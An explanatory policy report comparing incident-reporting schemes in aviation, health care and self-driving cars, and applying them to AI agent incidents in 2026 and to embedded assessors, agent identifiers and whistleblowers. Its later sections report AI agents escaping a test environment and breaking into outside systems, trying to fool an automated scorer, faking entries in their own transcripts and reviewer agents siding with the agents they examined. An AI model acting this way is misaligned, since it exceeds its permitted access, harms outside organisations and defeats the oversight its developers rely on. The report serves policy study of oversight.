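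Aviation also has reporting schemes for companies. AIN (2023) reports that the FAA forgoes civil penalties when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and takes corrective action. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) sets out such a scheme for aircraft manufacturers. These schemes are closer models for AI developers than anonymous reports from pilots, because the regulator knows who the company is and can check whether it has fixed the problem. The schemes don't protect the company from claims by people it harmed.

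Two details of the rules for individuals would still be useful. The FAA's ten days can start when a pilot *should* have known about a violation, so a developer under the same rule couldn't extend its protection by leaving its logs unread. In Denmark, each side must report to keep its own immunity. That rule would put pressure on a developer to report whenever its agent left traces that the affected organisation might notice.

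Protecting individual staff also makes sense inside AI companies. An engineer who sees an agent enter someone else's network may fear dismissal more than the company fears a fine, and is much more like a pilot than the company is. NASA's paper warns that schemes run by a single company are vulnerable because staff may withhold reports and managers may suppress findings that make the company look bad. An outside recipient that hides the engineer's name would avoid both problems, provided the details of the incident didn't reveal who had been on duty.

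## Which works better, compulsory or voluntary reporting?

Protections make reporting less risky, but a company that wants to keep an incident secret can still stay out of a voluntary scheme. A legal duty gives that company something to lose by keeping quiet. It also sets out which events every company must report and in what form, so a regulator should be able to compare companies.

The main argument for voluntary reporting is that the reports explain more. A pilot who chooses to report a mistake usually wants the problem fixed and so explains what led up to it, while a company that has to report may send only what its lawyers consider the legal minimum. Voluntary schemes can also collect near misses, which are so common that a duty to report every one would be a heavy burden. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite a hospital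 study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a law that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all of them.

### Hospitals

American hospitals have both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Staff are supposed to record harm to patients in the hospital's own systems. The hospital must then report certain kinds of harm to federal or state authorities, and it can choose to report others.

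The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm hospital incident reporting systems capture. Both studies concerned patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators started with harm they had already identified among a nationally representative sample of patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on the same events. Because the investigators knew about the harm from another source, they could estimate what share of it was reported.

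Hospital systems had captured an estimated 14% of the harm. Most of the rest went unreported because staff had not thought the event was reportable (61% of all cases). In the other 25%, staff commonly reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Some staff may have been hiding mistakes.

The update, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, came out in July 2025 and covered patients discharged in October 2018. The 770 patients in the sample suffered 299 harm events, some patients more than one. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events and had missed 49% of them. Investigators couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, which leaves about 35% that hospitals had definitely captured.

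This is still well above 14%, but some of the improvement may come from a broader measure. The 2012 figure was for incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure also included other surveillance, such as reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined which of the 94 captured events hospitals had reported to outside bodies.

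| Was the hospital required to report the event? | Captured events | Reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| No | 79 | 7 | 9% |

Hospitals were nearly four times as likely to report an event when reporting was compulsory, but they still failed to report two out of three of those events. The comparison is rough because fifteen events is a tiny sample, and the events they had to report tended to be more serious, so hospitals might have reported more of them even without the requirement. The voluntary count also leaves out reports to patient safety organizations, which the law keeps confidential, and investigators counted "don't know" as unreported.

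Even so, two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals often misunderstood the rules. One didn't report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

If hospitals capture at most about half of harmful events, and report a third of the captured events that the law requires them to report, only about one in six reportable events reaches an authority. A stricter duty to report would not help with events that hospitals never capture.

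### Nursing homes and medical devices

Nursing homes have a further reason to underreport falls, because the government publishes their fall rates. The rates on its Care Compare website come from the serious falls that homes must record in their assessments of residents. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* checked those assessments against hospital claims for residents admitted after a fall. The homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported the falls.

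A family using that website to choose a home could easily have picked one that looked safe because it underreported. This weakens the argument that compulsory reporting produces comparable data. The figures are comparable only if everyone reports a similar share of incidents, and a regulator can't check that without an independent source such as the hospital claims.

Medical device makers are more like AI developers, since they have to report failures of their own products. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This rule produces a very large number of reports. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's main device database, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, so voluntary reports from doctors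 and patients make up less than 5%.

Many of the compulsory reports arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the report arrived. Manufacturers met the deadline for 71% of the reports. About 4.5% arrived between one and six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived after more than six months. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

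BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release about the study, puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million. About 685,000 of those had unusable dates, which leaves about 600,000 known to be late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. A regulator could greatly reduce lateness by focusing on those three companies, and the same might be true in AI, where there are few large developers. But the study covered only reports that eventually arrived, so it would miss deaths that manufacturers never reported. It also couldn't detect whether a manufacturer gave a false date for when it learned of a death.

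The FDA warns against using its database of medical device reports to compare how often devices fail. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists under-reporting, inaccurate and unverified reports, and a lack of information about how often people use each device. The last problem would remain even if every manufacturer obeyed the law. Similarly, if one AI developer reports fifty incidents and another reports ten, a regulator can't tell whose agents cause incidents more often without knowing how many tasks each company's agents performed.

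### Bird strikes and railways

Voluntary reporting can work very well. Reporting to the FAA is mostly voluntary when a commercial aircraft hits a bird or other animal in the United States, yet Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions reach the agency's records. That is far better than the hospitals did under a legal duty to report. Several groups report the collisions, so an air traffic controller may report one that the pilot doesn't.

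It also helps that hardly anyone will blame an airline for a bird strike. The pilot and the airline lose nothing by reporting it, and the airport can use the information to keep birds away.

Railways are a less encouraging example. The US railway regulator set up a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, modelled on NASA's aviation system and also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, according to figures that Wei and Heim take from a 2022 government audit, and some later left because they thought the scheme ineffective. Railway companies vary in size, so these figures don't show what share of workers the scheme covered. But the scheme had the same confidentiality and operator as the aviation system, so those features alone can't explain why so many pilots report.

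An AI developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's network would probably be more reluctant to report it than an airline is to report a bird strike.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for AI agents because they act on their own, they can injure bystanders, and the companies that run them hold the recordings.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes. The order covers manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers manufacturers of "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

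A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The company also doesn't have to decide whether its system was at fault before reporting. Serious crashes include those in which someone died or went to hospital and those involving a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user (Mondaq, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*). The original deadline for reporting these was one day after the company heard about the crash.

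NHTSA had no comparable national data before the order, but the crash counts depended heavily on each carmaker's record-keeping. By the agency's first summary, in June 2022, carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance in about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often relied on customers to tell them. A carmaker that collected less data could therefore appear safer, and an AI developer that kept poor logs could appear safer for the same reason.

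#### The changes of 2025

NHTSA eased the order from 16 June 2025. There had been speculation that the new administration would repeal it, but the basic structure survived, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The main changes were these:

- Companies now have five days to report a serious crash (as Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains).
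- A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).
- Self-driving car companies don't have to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, according to ASA, a trade association for car repair businesses.

The extra days will matter only occasionally, mostly when a dangerous fault is still on the road. Ending duplicate reports is harder to judge. Duplicates make the data harder to read, and NHTSA warns that its charts can overcount crashes, partly because companies have reported the same crash with different details. But if a car's manufacturer and its operator describe a crash differently, a regulator knows to ask why. With AI agents, the developer and the deployer may each know things the other doesn't, so a rule that excused one from reporting whenever the other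 had reported could lose much of the evidence.

#### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Cruise's staff met several regulators that day and said nothing about the dragging. The law firm found that they meant to rely on a video of the crash to show it, but a bad internet connection probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars, maintains that the video it saw ended when the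 car first stopped. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, which the 2021 order required, also left out the dragging.

The DMV heard about it from another government agency and asked Cruise for the full video. It received the video on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

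The fines took longer. In June 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which also oversees robotaxi services, and in September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in an agreement that let it avoid a trial.

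The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is very little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt far more, because Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in its home state. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned within weeks. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The fear of losing a permit therefore probably gives a robotaxi company a stronger reason to report honestly than fines do. AI developers need no comparable permit to run agents on the internet, so a reporting law for them has to rely more heavily on fines.

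The reporting duty didn't make Cruise tell the truth, but it did produce a written account that officials could compare with the video, and the omission itself became an offence. The truth came out because more than one agency was investigating the crash and the DMV could insist on seeing the recording. Cruise could never have hidden that a crash had happened, because there were an injured woman, emergency crews and witnesses at the scene. When an agent quietly logs in to a stranger's server, a regulator has much less to compare the developer's account against.

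### Two tiers in European aviation

EU aviation law uses both methods. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and certain other staff to report events that appear on a detailed official list. They can report anything else they consider a hazard through a voluntary channel, which every organisation must provide.

An air traffic controller who sees an aircraft enter a runway without permission, for example, has 72 hours to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally the final results within three months. The authority adds the report to a shared European database.

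The list mostly defines events by what happened rather than by how much harm they caused. If an aircraft enters a runway without permission, that must be reported even if nobody was near it, and so must a near collision. The compulsory tier therefore includes many near misses, which people usually associate with voluntary schemes. Under the definitions in the American AI laws, by contrast, a developer often has to establish that someone was hurt, or that catastrophic risk has increased, before it has anything to report.

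The voluntary channel is for problems that nobody thought to put on the list. For example, a mechanic might report that two connectors are easy to confuse, though no one has confused them yet. If the organisation sees a possible safety risk in such a report, it must pass the details on to the authority. Staff who use either channel are protected from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

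### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim looked for patterns across nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe every reporting system in terms of seven choices.

| Design choice | Options | When each fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, or holding companies accountable | The two often need opposite designs, so separate systems may work better |
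| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Regulators usually run compulsory company reporting, while a body that can't punish anyone gains more trust; more groups should report when knowledge is scattered |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Sharing safety hazards helps others learn, but sharing security flaws can help attackers |
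| How far the danger got | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Near misses are good for learning and commoner than harm |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for severe harm; voluntary for near misses, lesser flaws and whatever outsiders notice |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity helps individuals who fear reprisals; companies under a duty to report usually give their names |
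| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, an audit or enforcement | National bodies suit severe or widely relevant incidents, and local or industry bodies suit the rest |

An incident caused by an AI agent can involve both safety and security. Wei and Heim treat safety as protecting outsiders from an AI system, and security as protecting the system from outsiders. When an agent breaks into a company, the developer has a safety incident and the victim has a security incident. A detailed report would help other developers learn from the incident, but it could also describe a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed.

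Knowledge of the harm AI agents cause is scattered among different people, much as it is with pesticides. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres each see part of the harm from pesticides, and the United States collects reports from all of them. With agents, the developer has the logs, but a server administrator or security researcher may be the first to notice a problem. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would miss what administrators and researchers know.

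Someone who notices an incident also has to know where to report it. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that takes reports of incidents ranging from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox for tip-offs, where it waited about 35 hours. A single contact point might have prevented that delay.

#### Where compulsion breaks down

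Vague reporting duties are easy to evade. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or that it concerned safety. One later recalled its cars over the problem it had denied. Precise wording can also leave loopholes. Some American breach-notification laws exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on that exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research that found consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

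Some doubt that AI companies would support a voluntary scheme like those in aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works very closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies could lead an AI regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise.

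For their comparison, Wei and Heim chose industries where reporting was already well established, so they can show what successful systems tend to look like but not whether reporting made those industries safer. They also didn't weigh reporting against other ways of achieving the same goals.

#### A narrow duty or a broad one?

Most of the research on AI favours combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, but researchers disagree about how much should be compulsory. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend making reports compulsory for a narrow set of severe events at first and leaving the rest voluntary. They worry that a broad duty would overwhelm the regulator with low-quality reports and discourage companies from cooperating, so they would extend the duty only as the regulator gained experience. They also warn that a purely voluntary system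 may miss events even if it protects reporters from liability.

Arnold and Llerena think existing laws are far too narrow. A developer often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, and they argue that reports exist to start that investigation. They would accept a broad duty to report because the reports can be short, and would keep narrow thresholds for more demanding disclosures.

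The Hugging Face break-in supports Arnold and Llerena's argument. It was one of the most informative AI incidents of the year, but California's officials decided that it fell below the threshold in the state's law. Gailmard and colleagues still have a point about overload, at least for near misses, since agents may try a forbidden login thousands of times a day. A list of reportable events, as in European aviation, could satisfy both concerns, because it can be short and precise without requiring anyone to have been hurt. For example, the criterion "An agent used a credential that nobody had given it to enter an outside system" is much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

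### How AI companies behaved in 2026

AI companies had few clear duties to report in 2026, so the year was an unplanned test of voluntary disclosure. At its best, voluntary disclosure worked very well. OpenAI notified more than 100 outside organisations, although no AI law required it to contact them. The public also learned far more about the Hugging Face break-in from the company's technical report and METR's investigation than California would have learned from its short compulsory form. This supports the claim that voluntary accounts are more informative.

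The companies were much worse at coming forward in the first place. The developer was the first to speak publicly, without a newspaper asking, in only two of the seven public cases whose dates appear earlier. These were Anthropic's disclosure in July and OpenAI's announcement about the bushfire data, and both came after the Hugging Face break-in had made the whole industry look through its records. In most of the other cases, a victim, a government or outside researchers told the public first. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, and they leave out any incident that a developer kept quiet.

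A company that discloses voluntarily also decides which questions to answer. OpenAI's first summary of the break-in left many unanswered, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out at the time. Outsiders couldn't tell how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, or how much effort it took to stop them. They also didn't know when OpenAI would resume testing the models, or with what safeguards. Later publications filled in some of this, but OpenAI chose when to release its own report and what to put in it.

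#### Do honest companies get punished?

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information would face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Much of what followed fits that prediction. OpenAI published the most information and received the most subpoenas and lawsuits. Anthropic also disclosed its incidents voluntarily, and it too received an FTC subpoena and formal questions from the AI Office. No comparable legal action is publicly known over the Gemini case, which Google disclosed only when a newspaper asked.

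But the evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI also had the most known incidents, including the most serious, so it would probably have attracted the most attention however it behaved. California's attorney general complains that the company revealed too little, so this complaint doesn't show that openness is penalised. Regulators may also be questioning Google privately.

Developers that have reported nothing are a better test of the complaint. Some may run their agents more carefully or on a smaller scale. Others may never have searched their logs, or may have found something and not disclosed it. Outsiders can't tell these developers apart, and none of them has had to explain itself in public as OpenAI has.

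A compulsory rule would remove some of this unfairness, because filing a report would no longer single a company out. But if officials investigated only the companies that filed reports, a developer could still avoid attention by not looking for incidents. The nursing homes with the lowest published rates of falls most needed checking, and a regulator would likewise have good reason to start its inspections with the AI developers that had reported nothing.

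## How can an incident surface if the developer says nothing?

Even when a developer says nothing, other people may hold evidence of an incident. The affected organisation has its logs, agents may have left files on public websites, and the developer's own staff may remember what they saw.

Companies often rely on people to spot what their software misses. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, but these were service failures such as outages. The study didn't measure how often agents harm outsiders or how often outsiders notice the harm, since a person who reports a failure may be one of the provider's own engineers. It also couldn't count incidents that neither people nor monitors caught. Customers complain quickly when a service they pay for stops working, but nobody complains when an agent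 quietly reads files on a stranger's server, so monitors may well be missing more of those cases.

### What the victim's logs show

A web server typically records the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page or file requested and any account used. The labour agency in the earlier example could see from such a log that someone had used an old password at four in the morning to download every employment table. But somebody has to check the log while it still exists, and many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 60 days, it would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach, which arrived after 83 days.

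Tracing the visitor is harder because the network address usually belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. The cloud company can identify the customer but will rarely do so for a stranger without a court order or a police request.

The cloud customer whose machine was used in an attack may be another victim. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reached the internet through a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could run code there because the customer's own security had failed. They had also found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. An investigator who traced the machine or the credentials would have arrived at someone with no connection to OpenAI.

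Agents' habits can help identify them when their addresses don't. The researchers who attributed the RubyGems attack to OpenAI relied heavily on similarities with agents the company had already acknowledged. METR has since published many more details of such habits. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, started their messages to one another with "zz" so that the messages would come first in reverse alphabetical order. A system administrator who finds hundreds of strange entries beginning with "zz" now has a lead, but not proof, because criminals can copy the habit and later models may not share it.

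### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier links an agent's traffic to whoever runs it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed attaching identifiers to agents' requests and outputs, so that the website or person receiving them could tell that an agent was involved and look up which one. The entry could name the underlying model, its developer and its deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed a separate identifier for each running copy of a system, because two copies of the same model can have different tasks and histories. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also proposed tying an agent to a person or company that is legally answerable for it.

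With such a mark, the labour agency's log would show the developer's name and a run number next to the four o'clock download. The agency could send the number to the developer, whose staff could find the right record without searching petabytes of data. The mark wouldn't have to reveal the customer's identity, since only the developer could match the number to a name. That protects privacy, but it also means the agency still needs the developer to answer.

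A digital signature is much harder to fake than an easily faked plain text label, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general standard for signing web requests in 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025, and a group at the task force started drafting a version for bots and agents. Signing is voluntary, so a website can't assume an unsigned visitor is human.

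Identifiers would probably have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI had deliberately let that model use live websites, so it could have attached an identifier to the model's requests. When the Hugging Face story broke in July, Services Australia could have searched its logs for that identifier and found the June visit within minutes, weeks before OpenAI did.

Marks identifying agent traffic would have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents off the internet, so it had no reason to mark traffic it didn't expect, and the agents got out through someone else's machine. An agent acting outside its instructions may carry no mark. A developer can make the mark harder to remove by adding it at the company's network gateway instead of in the agent's own software, but an agent that gets round the gateway also escapes the mark. Websites could refuse unmarked automated traffic,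 but an agent that uses a stolen password and browses slowly looks like a person.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

A victim can't tell from its logs why an agent broke in. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in how the developer built and trained the agent, in the circumstances it encountered, and in its own mistakes of observation or reasoning. An outsider can't tell these apart without the developer's records, and even those may not be enough to identify the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in 2025, the company could say only that a combination of changes "may have played a part".

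After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine such records. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the planned two. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that its search had linked to the main message board. Excluding duplicates, they had about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

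They couldn't run the internal model that was mainly responsible, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. This scope left out the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's safeguards and the quality of its response.

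METR had called for broader investigations after incidents of this kind than the one at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought. The investigators' private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others in the public version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

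The redactions may matter less than how the investigators had to read the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch any of them lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

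The outside investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A regulator's investigator, who doesn't need an invitation, would have less reason to weigh that concern.

OpenAI's technical report drew partly on the investigators' work, and they neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims. It is therefore hard to separate what they contributed from what OpenAI would have published anyway. Still, outsiders no longer have to take OpenAI's word on several points:

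- Early press accounts had the agents looking for the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.
- At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake some entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and not people.
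- The test contributed to the behaviour. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had asked for this question, and the answer is partly convenient for it, but the transcripts support it.

The inquiry could not have revealed the incident, because it began only after the attack was public. A developer that wants to keep an incident secret won't invite investigators.

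### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside experts who work inside an AI company, so they may be there before anyone knows an incident has happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Someone reading transcripts from training might have caught it.

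#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company supplied six METR staff with equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

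Those redactions can be extensive. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

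An unreported break-in would be easier to describe than a research programme, and would reveal fewer secrets. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, which would include any incident a company had kept quiet. If the same terms applied to a report on incidents, METR could perhaps say only that it had found something important and couldn't describe it. That would be enough to prompt questions from a regulator or a journalist.

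#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary by assessor.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, including during internal use | OpenAI may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
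| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

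METR's assignment looks the most likely to turn up an unknown incident. OpenAI says METR will search for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

The restriction on Transluce is serious because internal models were behind the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face attack. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff could find a similar case in the transcripts and be unable to publish it. They would include it in the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors couldn't later claim that they hadn't known, even if they decided to say nothing.

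OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-like access in September. Transluce says it doesn't have this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

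Employees' statements are also hard to publish. Apollo must either confirm them independently or get OpenAI to attest to them formally, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

It is less clear what assessors should do about a victim. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can report incidents, but that there are no standards for how they should report their findings. Transluce's published terms do not include a right to warn an outside organisation. An assessor who discovered that an agent had taken a hospital's passwords would apparently have to ask OpenAI to warn the hospital.

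### Staff

An employee may know about an incident that no victim has noticed and no assessor has looked for. Whether the employee can safely report it depends on what happened and whom they tell.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain staff for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An ordinary engineer who came across the Medicare breach would probably have had no protection under this law, because managing such risks was not their job and the damage was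 modest.

California's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they reasonably believe to be illegal, even if they turn out to be wrong about the law. An engineer who reasonably believed that an agent's break-in violated computer crime law could rely on it.

EU law goes further in some ways. Its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous tips since November 2025. The directive also protects contractors and former employees. It can protect someone who goes to the press too, for example if the authorities did not act on an earlier report in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the protection applies through the national laws of EU countries, and most of the relevant engineers work in California.

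Neither Californian law mentions telling the affected organisation or an independent evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows why that matters. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the decision was not about raising safety concerns or speaking out.

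The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. An employee deciding whether to speak to an evaluator is in much the same position. People on the pre-approved lists for embedded assessors at least know that the company allows the conversation, so they have less reason to keep quiet than everyone else.

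### Public channels

Members of the public can also use California's reporting channel, but under SB 53 the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The reporting form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a victim can hardly answer without knowing which model was involved. The channel could still be useful to a researcher with a well-documented case.

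Public databases are better for preserving cases than for discovering them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and, as Sidhu and colleagues mention, ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable news media, so it records an incident only after journalists have reported it. An agency puzzled by a strange login could search either collection for similar cases and find out whose agents had behaved that way before, but the editors of these collections can't demand a developer's logs.

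Reporters can act on a tip from someone who is afraid to be named. Their questions can then end a company's silence, as happened with Google and the Gemini hacks, because the company expects a story whether or not it answers. But a newspaper needs a source, and an editor will be more interested in a story about three hacked companies than in one about a few tables copied from a labour agency.

### How exposure changes the decision

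In the earlier cost model, a developer compares the cost of disclosing an incident with the cost of silence, which depends on the chance *q* that somebody else exposes it. If several routes work independently, the incident stays secret only when all of them fail:

q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

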